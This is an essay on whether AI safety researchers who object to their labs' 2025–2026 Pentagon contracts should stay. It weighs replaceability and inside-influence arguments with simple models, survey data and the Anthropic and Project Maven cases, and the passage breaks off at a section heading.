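# Replaceability and Inside Influence: Two Arguments for AI Safety Researchers Staying at Labs with Defense Contracts

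## The contracts and the choice facing safety researchers

AI safety researchers work to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. The companies that build the most capable models employ such researchers. Since 2025, several of these companies, including Anthropic (which makes the model Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), have sold models to the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. Some safety researchers object to the terms of those sales but stay in their jobs.

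Safety researchers at labs with defense contracts can give two reasons for staying. The replaceability argument is that a less careful person or company would take over the work, so leaving would change little or make things worse. The inside-influence argument is that people inside a company can improve the terms and safeguards under which the military uses its models.

### How safety work reaches the military

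Safety researchers may never see a defense contract, but most of their work ends up in the model or the software around it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, build filters that check its inputs and outputs, and monitor usage for abuse. Together, these safeguards make up the safety stack, which the company sells along with the model.

Anthropic made Claude Gov, a version of Claude, for classified networks. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), which draws on public material and unnamed private sources, says the model was trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) could block a query or flag it for later study. It also says that Anthropic engineers helped install the system and could monitor queries. OpenAI's later agreement is similar. According to AI Spectrum India, OpenAI keeps control of its classifiers and monitoring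 and will not supply a model without safety training. Under those terms, the Pentagon cannot buy the model without the safety researchers' work.

The military is also meant to get new models soon after the public does. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of January 2026 made delivery of vendors' newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release a main purchasing criterion. It also promised leading models to three million military and civilian staff through a portal called GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models were added on 31 August. Companies do adapt models for government, as Anthropic did, but training that a researcher did with ordinary customers in mind can still reach military users a month after release.

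Safety work also helps labs sell models to the military, because military buyers want models that follow instructions and do not fail unpredictably, and much safety research aims at that. A safety researcher who objects to the contracts therefore helps restrict military use of the model but also makes it more attractive to the military. Moving to another team does not avoid this problem, because the other teams work on the same model.

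### The contracts, July 2025 to December 2026

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok (CDAO, 2025). The department could spend up to $200 million on each award but did not commit to spending that much. The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task over many steps, for a variety of missions. The department had already announced OpenAI's award, which DefenseScoop quoted it as saying was for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

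Anthropic's contract contained two red lines, meaning uses that a company says it will not allow. They were mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. By thezvi's account Claude Gov was still the only large language model running on classified networks in early March 2026. By then the terms were already in dispute:

- 9 January 2026. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so by early July.
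- 24 to 27 February. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the 24th and gave him until the 27th to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump then told the whole federal government to stop working with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement on the 27th and announced amendments the following Monday.
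- 3 to 6 March. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, the legal label by which the Pentagon barred Anthropic's models from its systems and from contractors' work for it. On the 6th the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove them.
- 1 May. The department announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks. Google was one of them. Its agreement reportedly allows any lawful government purpose, with some limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).
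- Late August. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. She found it to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported, and she blocked Trump's government-wide ban.
- 25 September. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act once Anthropic had refused the two uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

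By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved to other companies' models, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. So as of December 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI supply the Pentagon, but Anthropic does not.

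### What "any lawful use" permits

Any-lawful-use terms, which officials also call "all lawful use" or "all lawful purposes", let the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. Defense One (2026) explained that in practice, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

A red line therefore matters where it forbids something legal. Surveillance is the clearest case. Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official whom thezvi quoted at length, pointed out that intelligence agencies may already buy and analyze commercial records on Americans, such as location data and browsing histories. Many people would call this surveillance, though the agencies do not, and a language model makes it far cheaper. According to thezvi's sources, the Anthropic talks broke down because the Pentagon, which had conceded other wording late in the negotiation,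 insisted on being able to analyze third-party data on Americans in bulk.

OpenAI's contract forbids its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes that policy, so the gap between the law and the red line on weapons depends partly on the department.

The all-lawful-use clause may also affect safety researchers' own work. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that a company under such a clause could not legally build its safety stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, though he added that they could be wrong. OpenAI has in effect bet that they are. It accepted the clause and relies heavily on its safety stack to enforce three red lines of its own. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military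 AI* lists these as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

Pentagon officials defended the clause by saying that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They objected to a private company dictating how the government may use AI for national security. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request "simple, commonsense" in remarks that Common Dreams quoted, and warned that Anthropic's limits could jeopardize operations. The appeals court majority took seriously the danger that a model might shut down in the middle of a mission. There is also a democratic argument for the clause, because nobody elected the staff of an AI company, whereas voters can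 remove a government, and courts and Congress can restrain it.

### Who faces the choice

Plenty of people accept that case, including some who work at AI companies. Even Amodei, who refused the clause, does not oppose military work. "I believe we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries", he told CBS News, as reported by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's statement on the dispute said that it had never objected to a particular military operation and that military decisions belong to the department. A researcher who thinks that the law and elected officials should set the limits needs neither of the two arguments to justify staying, because they already consider the work legitimate.

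The question of whether to stay arises only for researchers who object to the contracts, and their objections differ. Some support military work but dislike the any-lawful-use terms, so a better contract would resolve their objection. Others oppose building tools for war under any contract. The inside-influence argument is weaker for them, because their influence could only reduce the harm from work they still think the company should not be doing.

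### The two arguments, premise by premise

The replaceability argument runs as follows.

1. If a safety researcher leaves, the company will find someone else to do the same work about as well.
2. If departures did cost the Pentagon a supplier, another company would sell it a comparable model on terms no stricter.
3. The replacement, whether a person or a company, would be no more careful than the one who left, and quite possibly less.
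4. People are responsible only for the counterfactual effect of what they do: the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise.
5. Therefore leaving prevents no harm and may add some, and a researcher who objects to the contract does no wrong by staying.

Either premise 1 or premise 2, if true, is enough to keep the military supplied, so leaving can limit military use only if both are false. The argument needs premise 3 to show that leaving makes things worse. Without it, the argument shows only that leaving is pointless, which is no reason against leaving. Premise 4 is a moral claim, so evidence about hiring or procurement can't settle it.

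In February, OpenAI signed the day after Anthropic refused. This appears to strongly support premise 2, but whether OpenAI's terms were "no stricter" is disputed. OpenAI maintained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its contract has better guarantees than Anthropic's original one, but thezvi found no support for that in the wording OpenAI first released.

The inside-influence argument has more parts.

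1. The terms or safeguards of the deployment are still open to change.
2. A safety researcher has some means of changing them, for instance by building the safeguards, by advising the people who negotiate, or by having skills that the company is afraid to lose.
3. The researcher will use those means, and will keep using them as pay, loyalty and habit build up.
4. The researcher could not achieve as much by leaving, even with a public statement.
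5. The improvement outweighs whatever the researcher's work adds to the uses they object to.
6. Therefore staying is justified for as long as all of this remains true.

OpenAI has proposed something close to premise 2 as company policy. A source told Axios that during the February talks, OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models and to advise the government on risks. Premise 5 is difficult for a researcher without a clearance, who cannot see what happens on a classified network and so has little way of knowing whether the good they do there exceeds the harm. The argument also no longer gives a reason to stay once the terms are fixed or the researcher has stopped trying.

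The replaceability and inside-influence arguments are hard to combine, because a researcher whom the company can easily replace has little leverage over it. A researcher can hold both by claiming that the company could easily hire someone with the same technical skill but not someone as willing to object. That seems reasonable to believe about some researchers, but it commits them to objecting.

Researchers have three options, though people often treat the decision as a choice between staying and leaving. They can stay and keep silent. They can stay and object, which the literature on organizations calls "voice" and which includes argument, petition, negotiation and protest. The OpenAI and Google employees who signed a letter in February backing Anthropic's stand were using voice. Researchers can also leave, which is called "exit", either quietly or with a public statement, as two Google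 DeepMind researchers did in October.

If the replaceability argument is sound, it excuses researchers who stay silent as much as those who object. The inside-influence argument gives much less support for staying silent. A researcher can make a real contribution to the safety stack by improving a filter without protesting, but this doesn't change the contract terms. Proving that leaving is futile would not show that silence is acceptable, because objecting from within might achieve more than leaving or staying silent.

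## If one researcher leaves, who fills the gap?

The first premise of the replaceability argument, that the company will find an equally good replacement, is a matter of degree. Whether a resignation prevents any harm depends on three quantities:

- h, the harm that the researcher's work adds through the uses they object to
- h′, the harm that a replacement would add in the same post
- r, the probability that the company refills the post

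If the researcher stays, their work adds h. If they leave, the post adds r × h′ on average. Leaving therefore prevents

h − r·h′

Suppose a researcher has h = 1 and a less careful replacement has h′ = 1.5. If r is 0.5, leaving prevents 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, a quarter of the harm. If r is 0.8, leaving adds 0.2 because 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If r is 2/3, leaving makes no net difference.

More generally, leaving makes things worse only if h′ is larger than h/r. When r is 0.8, the replacement would have to do over 25% more harm than the person who left. When r is 0.5, they would have to do more than twice as much. If the replacement does the same harm or less, leaving is never worse than staying, however quickly the company hires them.

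Slow hiring also lowers r. If a post stays empty for six months of the next two years, r over that period is 0.75, even if the company was always going to fill it. In the example, leaving would then add 0.125, compared with 0.5 if the replacement had started the next day.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher William MacAskill used this kind of calculation to compare careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she turned hers down, someone slightly less efficient might take it and save nine. So by taking the job, she would save only one extra life a week. MacAskill concluded that she would do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of her salary, because nobody else would make those donations in her place.

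He then extended the argument to what he called morally controversial careers, including work for arms companies. He argued that an engineer at a petrochemical company makes people worse off only if she causes more emissions than whoever would otherwise have had her job. He went further with a financial trader whose speculation hurts the global poor, arguing that if she would do less harm than her replacement, she has an ethical reason to take the job even if it doesn't let her donate more. Safety researchers make a very similar argument when they stay so that someone careless doesn't get the post.

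MacAskill assumed that r is about 1, because lucrative jobs are competitive. He also needed h to be lower than h′. In his real-life example, Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler kept h lower by deliberately running the factories less efficiently than another owner would have. Researchers who defend staying at a lab don't usually propose to do their jobs badly, so they have to keep h below h′ in some other way, by making the model safer or its use more restricted.

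The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which started in 2012, made replaceability one of its key early ideas and then spent several years qualifying it. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd saw from the start that a replacement has to come from somewhere. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the resulting chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". Suppose a safety researcher leaves Google, Google hires someone from Anthropic, and Anthropic hires someone from a university. Google's post is full again, but the university has lost a researcher, and someone has moved from Anthropic, which the Pentagon dropped, to Google, which supplies it. The full calculation has to include every move in the chain and whatever the first researcher does next.

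In a comment under Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd also denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people that their net direct impact in a harmful job was zero. But 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) conceded that the organization had sometimes come close in its early days, by suggesting that a person's direct impact is typically near zero and using this as a partial defense of taking potentially harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours apologized for that, and for being slow to correct people who misused the idea.

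The 2015 post kept the principle that people should compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, but dropped the assumption that the alternative is easy to know. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be much better than the next one. And a job that appears to do a lot of harm still does a lot if its true impact is half as large. The post also gave moral reasons against taking part in harm that would happen anyway, but these concern responsibility and don't change the calculation.

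### Why r is rarely 0 or 1

Supply and demand gives a rough way to estimate r. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies it to people entering a field, and the same reasoning works in reverse for people leaving one.

The estimate depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of labor supply, eS, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of labor demand, eD, is the percentage change in the number of people companies want to employ for the same rise in pay. It is negative because companies want fewer people when pay is higher.

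Suppose N people do a certain kind of work and one of them withdraws. Companies are now one person short, so they bid up pay by some small amount, say x percent. The higher pay attracts N × eS × x/100 new people. It also leads companies to give up N × |eD| × x/100 posts. Pay stops rising when these two numbers add up to one, because the gap has then closed. The part of the gap that closes because companies employ fewer people is

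|eD| / (eS + |eD|)

When one worker withdraws, employment falls by |eD| / (eS + |eD|) of a worker, where eS and eD are the elasticities of labor supply and demand. New people fill the rest of the gap, so the share replaced is r = eS / (eS + |eD|).

With eS = 0.5 and eD = −1, employment falls by 1/1.5, or two thirds of a job, and r is one third. Leaving would then make things worse only if a replacement did more than three times as much harm as the researcher. If the two elasticities are the same size, r is one half. For r to be 1, companies would have to keep the same number of posts whatever the wage, or have an unlimited supply of people at the current wage. For r to be 0, higher pay would have to attract nobody, or companies would have to drop the post rather than pay any more.

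One resignation usually won't affect the market, since no company recalculates its salaries over one person. But if a thousand resignations would have an effect, each must on average have a thousandth of that effect. In practice, each resignation has a small chance of leading some company to cut or add a post, and the formula averages over those chances.

Todd, in the same comment under Kuhn's post, estimated that adding one worker to a field typically creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. That puts r between 0.2 and 0.8 as well, a range that contains the example's break-even point of 2/3. Measuring the elasticities for a particular job doesn't narrow the range much. 80,000 Hours mentions two studies of how the supply of nurses to a single hospital responds to pay. One put the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. If eD were −1, r would be between 0.57 and 0.79 using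 the first estimate and 0.09 using the second. An estimate for safety researchers is unlikely to be better, because there are far fewer of them than nurses and their work is much less uniform.

The market model also fails for some jobs. When the number of places is fixed, as with training posts for British doctors, someone on the waiting list takes any place that opens, so r is close to 1. A lab team with a set headcount and many good applicants is in much the same position. In very specialized fields, by contrast, employers often hire anyone who meets their standard and still have vacancies. The post's examples were GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the trading firm Jane Street. When someone leaves an employer like these, it loses almost a whole person's work, so r is close to 0. The author expected this to become more common as people gain seniority and specialized skills.

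### When the work reduces harm

So far h has been a single number, but it combines the two effects of safety work: making the model more useful to the military and preventing some harm.

On the protective side alone, let c be the harm that a researcher prevents through care, for instance by building a better filter or objecting to a risky deployment, and let c′ be the harm that a replacement would prevent. Staying then prevents c − r·c′ more harm than leaving, which is the same calculation as Sophie's. This protective value falls as the researcher becomes more replaceable. If the replacement would be just as careful, with c and c′ both equal to 1, staying is worth 0.8 when r is 0.2 but only 0.1 when r is 0.9.

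The two arguments for staying are therefore in tension, even apart from the question of leverage. The replaceability argument requires a high r, while the inside-influence argument requires a low r or a large gap between c and c′. In 2015, 80,000 Hours described two corresponding errors: some people used replaceability to dismiss the harm in a job, and others used it to dismiss the good. It would be inconsistent to discount one and count the other in full, unless there is reason to think a replacement would differ in just that respect.

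There might be such a reason. Let u be what the researcher adds to the uses they object to, so that h = u − c. In the earlier example h was 1, which could come from u = 2 and c = 1. The effect of leaving then depends on what kind of person takes over. With r at 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Replacement | u′ | c′ | h′ | Harm that leaving prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same output, same care | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
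| Same output, half the care | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Half the output, half the care | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Half the output, same care | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving makes things worse only in the second row, where the replacement would match the researcher's output but not their care. This is also the only case where the replaceability and inside-influence arguments fit together. A replacement who is worse at both would strengthen the case for leaving, because the company would have a less useful model to sell.

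The result changes for a researcher who prevents more harm than they add. If u = 1 and c = 2, for example, h is −1, so leaving adds harm unless the company is certain to find someone as good. The harm this researcher prevents is a sound reason to stay, but replaceability weakens it. If r is 0.8 and the replacement would be equally good, staying is worth only 0.2. If nobody would take the post, staying is worth 1.

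The plausibility of the second row depends on what the researcher does. Output and care often come from the same skill, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, and a replacement with that skill would probably supply both. A replacement is more likely to match the researcher's output but not their care when that care involves things the job description leaves out, such as checking for a misuse that no manager has asked about, or telling the people negotiating a contract that a safeguard won't work. A researcher who does none of these things has little reason to expect a replacement to be less careful.

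### Who would take the job

AI safety researchers have argued about this for years. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an online post that predates the current contracts, Ellen objected to safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that it helps the companies turn models into products and recruit idealistic staff, and that managers can reassign researchers to work they never signed up for. A commenter gave the standard reply that if you don't take the job, someone less skilled and less motivated by safety will.

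The reply conflates a replacement's motivation with their skill. A researcher has a reason to stay if their replacement would be less motivated by safety, but may have a reason to leave if the replacement would be less skilled, at least for someone who thinks the company's products do harm. Ellen said that he would rather see less talented people join the labs. The commenter made a better point about culture. An organization's beliefs tend to converge, so an employee who keeps arguing that the technology is dangerous changes what their colleagues think. A replacement who produces the same work but cares less about safety might not.

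Ellen also complained that people consider the decision only as individuals, and the formula does describe one departure at a time. If fifty careful researchers left together, the company would soon run out of similar people to hire, so r would fall, which favors leaving, and h′ would rise, which favors staying. Fifty resignations could have a large effect, good or bad, even if one would have none.

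80,000 Hours took the other side despite its doubts about replaceability, and its reasons don't depend on r being high. A member of its staff replied to Ellen that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. The organization's published advice, which Ellen quoted, was that a careful leading lab could be a force for good, that such jobs build skills and connections, and that the answer varies by person and role.

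Surveys give some idea of how many people would accept defense work, which affects r. The most direct one is now six years old. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI professionals at US companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Only 160 of the about 4,000 people emailed replied. Of those who gave a view on working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

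In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one hypothetical contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about using machine learning to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. About 20 people saw each version, so the 42% was eight people. Aiken and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if their employer bid. For battlefield projects, the most common answer was that they would avoid working on them. Resigning, or threatening to, was among the rarest answers.

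Leading researchers objected more strongly, at least to weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organization decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. The share who would actually resign is presumably smaller, since saying so in a survey has no consequences.

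A larger survey also found that engineers' attitudes depend on how AI would be used. The research institute RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that at least a third of the respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET later compared the two surveys and noted that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, though most accepted a wide variety of other military uses. RAND asked whether people felt comfortable with a use, which is a weaker test than asking whether they would work on it.

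These figures suggest that r is fairly high for most jobs. A company needs only one willing, qualified person per vacancy, and two people in five were willing to work even on the battlefield project. The response rates were about 4% for Aiken and colleagues and 1% for RAND, so the true shares could be quite different, but they would have to be much lower to leave a large lab without applicants. The surveys can't show how people react to any-lawful-use terms, because the questions in all three were about particular uses. Someone who would gladly predict hurricanes but would refuse to help build weapons can't choose between them when a single contract covers both.

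All three surveys also predate the military's use of large language models on its classified networks, and research on this question was already thin. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found only one contemporary study of how far ethical concerns affect companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon. Two letters from February 2026, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), are a more recent sign of discontent. In them, coalitions that included staff of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse unrestricted military use. However, the signers aren't a random sample, and most presumably kept their jobs.

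The surveys are also relevant to h′. Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked for a company with Pentagon contracts were more positive about such work, and some respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected where they chose to work. If people sort themselves this way, whoever applies to OpenAI or Google in late 2026, after a year of headlines about military contracts, will probably mind those contracts less than the person who resigned over them, and so be less likely to object. The replacement may still build the filters just as well, because an engineer who believes in military work has good reason to want a model that doesn't fail in the field.

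### Junior and senior posts

Junior posts are probably easy to refill. Washington State University's *The State of the Tech Job Market in 2026* (July 2026) described a growing number of candidates preparing for interviews at AI companies, naming OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the weapons maker Anduril. Marketplace reported that slower hiring at big technology companies had pushed graduates toward defense firms, including one student who did not want to work in military technology but had no other offer. In May 2025, The Harvard Crimson described a small but growing number of Harvard students entering the defense sector. These reports cover applicants in general, not safety researchers, but a junior safety post at a famous lab is hardly less attractive than the jobs they describe.

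Senior posts are harder to judge. Few people have led the safety training of a frontier model, and most of them work at a handful of companies that compete for them. A lab can hire from a rival, but that moves the vacancy to the rival without increasing the number of experienced people, so eS is very low in the short run. But labs with large budgets may also be willing to pay almost anything, which makes |eD| low too, and r depends on the ratio of the two. If eS were 0.1 and eD were −0.2, r would be one third. With eS at 0.5 and the same demand, it would be 0.71. A quick replacement is even less likely when the job requires a security clearance, as some work on classified networks does.

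When a senior researcher has a low r, their leaving prevents most of the harm their work adds or, if their work protects people on balance, removes most of that protection. A low r also gives them more bargaining power, which is a reason to consider threatening to leave before doing so.

Researchers at a lab can estimate r and h′ better than any survey. The 2015 post from 80,000 Hours advised job applicants to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. An employee can check how long the team's last few vacancies stayed open, who filled them, and whether the new hires ever raised a concern about the contracts.

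### If a model can do the work

Leading labs increasingly use their own models to write code and do parts of their research. The market calculation doesn't capture how this affects replaceability, because r has so far stood for the chance that the company hires another person. Harm depends on whether the work gets done. 80,000 Hours raised this problem in its economics post, noting that a company might respond to a change in wages by changing its existing staff's hours, and that people should ultimately care more about an industry's output than its headcount.

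The same post suggested that companies in knowledge-based industries would keep hiring even when pay rose, because they couldn't easily replace people with anything else. Automation undermines that assumption. If a model is a good substitute for a researcher, the company has less need to refill the position, so |eD| rises and the chance of another hire falls. Because the model can do the work, r as originally defined might drop to 0.3 even as the chance that the work gets done rises to 0.9. A researcher who used the first number would greatly overestimate the effect of leaving.

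Colleagues using AI agents will probably take over routine work first, such as running evaluations or training a filter on known examples of misuse. It is harder to predict how careful they will be. A colleague with several agents may check less of the work than the researcher did, which would produce the equal output and lower care that the case for staying requires. Or the agents may run more tests than a person ever had time for, and the replacement's care (c′) could turn out higher than the researcher's (c).

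Automation may also make some people harder to replace. If models do most of the technical work, the tasks left for people include deciding which uses are unacceptable and telling a manager when a model isn't ready for a particular use. A company can't replace the people who do this with more computing power, but it could leave the role unfilled. For a researcher who mainly does this work, r may be low even if the rest of their job is easy to automate. Whether their staying protects anyone still depends on whether the company listens to them.

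## If one company refuses, will another sign?

Even a safety researcher whom nobody could replace may make no difference to the military, because the Pentagon can buy from another company. Premise 2 of the replaceability argument holds that the Pentagon will do so, on terms that are no stricter. It helps to test separately whether the military would get a model, how long it would have to wait, and what it would be allowed to do with the model. People who say "if we don't, someone else will" usually mean only that the military will get a model.

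### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

The Pentagon was already talking to other suppliers before it broke with Anthropic. In February, Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time. By 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, the other three had agreed to "lawful" use of their models, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). That week xAI had become the second company, after Anthropic, with approval for classified work. According to thezvi, OpenAI began negotiating a classified deal on Wednesday the 25th, a day before Anthropic refused. OpenAI signed on Friday evening, within hours of Trump's ban.

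WKBW's *Pentagon inks deals with tech giants* lists the eight companies that had signed by 1 May: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February. That count somewhat overstates the number of substitutes for Claude, since several of these companies mainly provide cloud computing or chips. The Commercial Dispatch noted that Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified systems, and that it was unclear how much the new agreements changed.

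Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, promising that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model". It also quotes Rand Waldron, an executive at Oracle, a supplier: "They want to replace Anthropic with four model providers."

So the military did get a model, and soon had several, but signing a contract doesn't make a model ready to use. Claude was the first model on the classified networks, and in early March neither OpenAI's nor xAI's was ready to run there. Michael explained that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, so he couldn't "just turn on a few other models".

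Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude after banning it. The model ran inside the Maven Smart System, software from the data-analysis company Palantir that the military used to find and rank targets in the war with Iran. McNamee reported for Capital Brief that, according to two sources who spoke to the Washington Post, the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was phased in. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, which relied on CBS News, also described more routine work, such as summarizing long reports and organizing logistics data.

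The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, a little over seven months after the break. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok reached the unclassified GenAI.mil portal only at the end of August. The 180-day deadline that the chief information officer had set on 6 March passed on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September.

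It is harder to tell how much the department lost by switching. Michael said that it had "been great", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had led the department's side of the dispute, so he was unlikely to say otherwise. He could still be right, because new models come out every few months and the replacements had an extra half a year of progress behind them. But in May, Defense One reported that the Pentagon was interested in Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and that the government had drafted policies to let agencies use it.

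The delay had some value for people who share Anthropic's objections. Thezvi described the original contract, including its red lines, as still in force in early March, so for some months the only language model in use on classified networks still came with those red lines. Seven months is 29% of the two years from February 2026, so r for the company is at least 0.71. It could be a good deal higher, since other models took over Maven well before October. The delay prevented nothing if the Pentagon never intended to cross the red lines, as its officials maintain.

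### The terms the other companies accepted

The contracts are mostly secret, but the public details suggest that the terms got looser from one company to the next. Anthropic's 2025 contract had two red lines. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Google accepted all lawful uses in late April and agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to reporting by The Information summarized in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Redmond Channel Partner (2026) noted that the phrase "lawful operational use" in the May agreements gives the department more freedom than Anthropic's terms would have.

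This is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that a less careful company fills the gap, because Anthropic could not have kept its 2025 contract after the Pentagon demanded a new one. The right comparison is between what OpenAI signed and what Anthropic would have signed if it had given in. Thezvi found that OpenAI's first version included much or all of the wording that Anthropic had rejected. If so, the Pentagon got roughly the terms it would have got anyway, and Anthropic's refusal didn't make them worse. The refusal may have kept Anthropic's own engineers and filters off the classified networks, which matters if they were better than OpenAI's.

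The refusal may even have improved the terms for a while. On the Monday after it signed, OpenAI announced new wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially bought data. The Anthropic talks had failed on nearly the same point. Carson, the former Pentagon official, showed how a determined government lawyer could get around the wording, but he thought it an improvement if the department acted in good faith. OpenAI won this wording when the Pentagon's only working classified model belonged to a company it had just banned. Google got less two months later, when the Pentagon had other suppliers under contract. This is consistent with each new supplier weakening the next one's bargaining position, though Google may have asked for less.

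The next company to refuse will have less leverage than Anthropic did. Michael traced the Pentagon's alarm to January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael said it made the department's leaders realize that they depended on one company "without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026). They then looked for alternatives, including outside the big labs. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were calling small defense AI startups by April. Anthropic was hard to replace in February partly because nobody at the Pentagon had tried to replace it. If another company refuses in 2027, the Pentagon might be delayed by only a few weeks.

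### Project Maven after Google

The Maven Smart System grew out of an earlier refusal. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that identifies objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the image recognition. After employees protested, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Palantir took over the central role, and Anduril, then a two-year-old weapons startup, also won Maven work.

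Project Maven continued after Google left, and it did not visibly shrink. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. By 2026, software that had begun by labeling drone footage was helping to select targets in Iran, and it included a model from a company known for its caution.

Google's departure may have slowed Maven, but there is no comparable project to check this against. Google was easy to replace because it gave about nine months' notice and many contractors could build image-recognition software in 2018. By contrast, in February 2026 only four American companies were in talks to supply leading language models, and only Anthropic's was already working on the classified networks. The length of the delay seems to depend much more on the notice given and the number of capable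 rivals than on how famous the company is.

On contract terms, Maven supports the replaceability argument more strongly than the Anthropic case does. Palantir and Anduril were built to do defense work and faced no staff revolt comparable to Google's. Google's exit did not lead to a more restrained Maven, although Google might not have restrained it by staying either.

### The choice as a game between two companies

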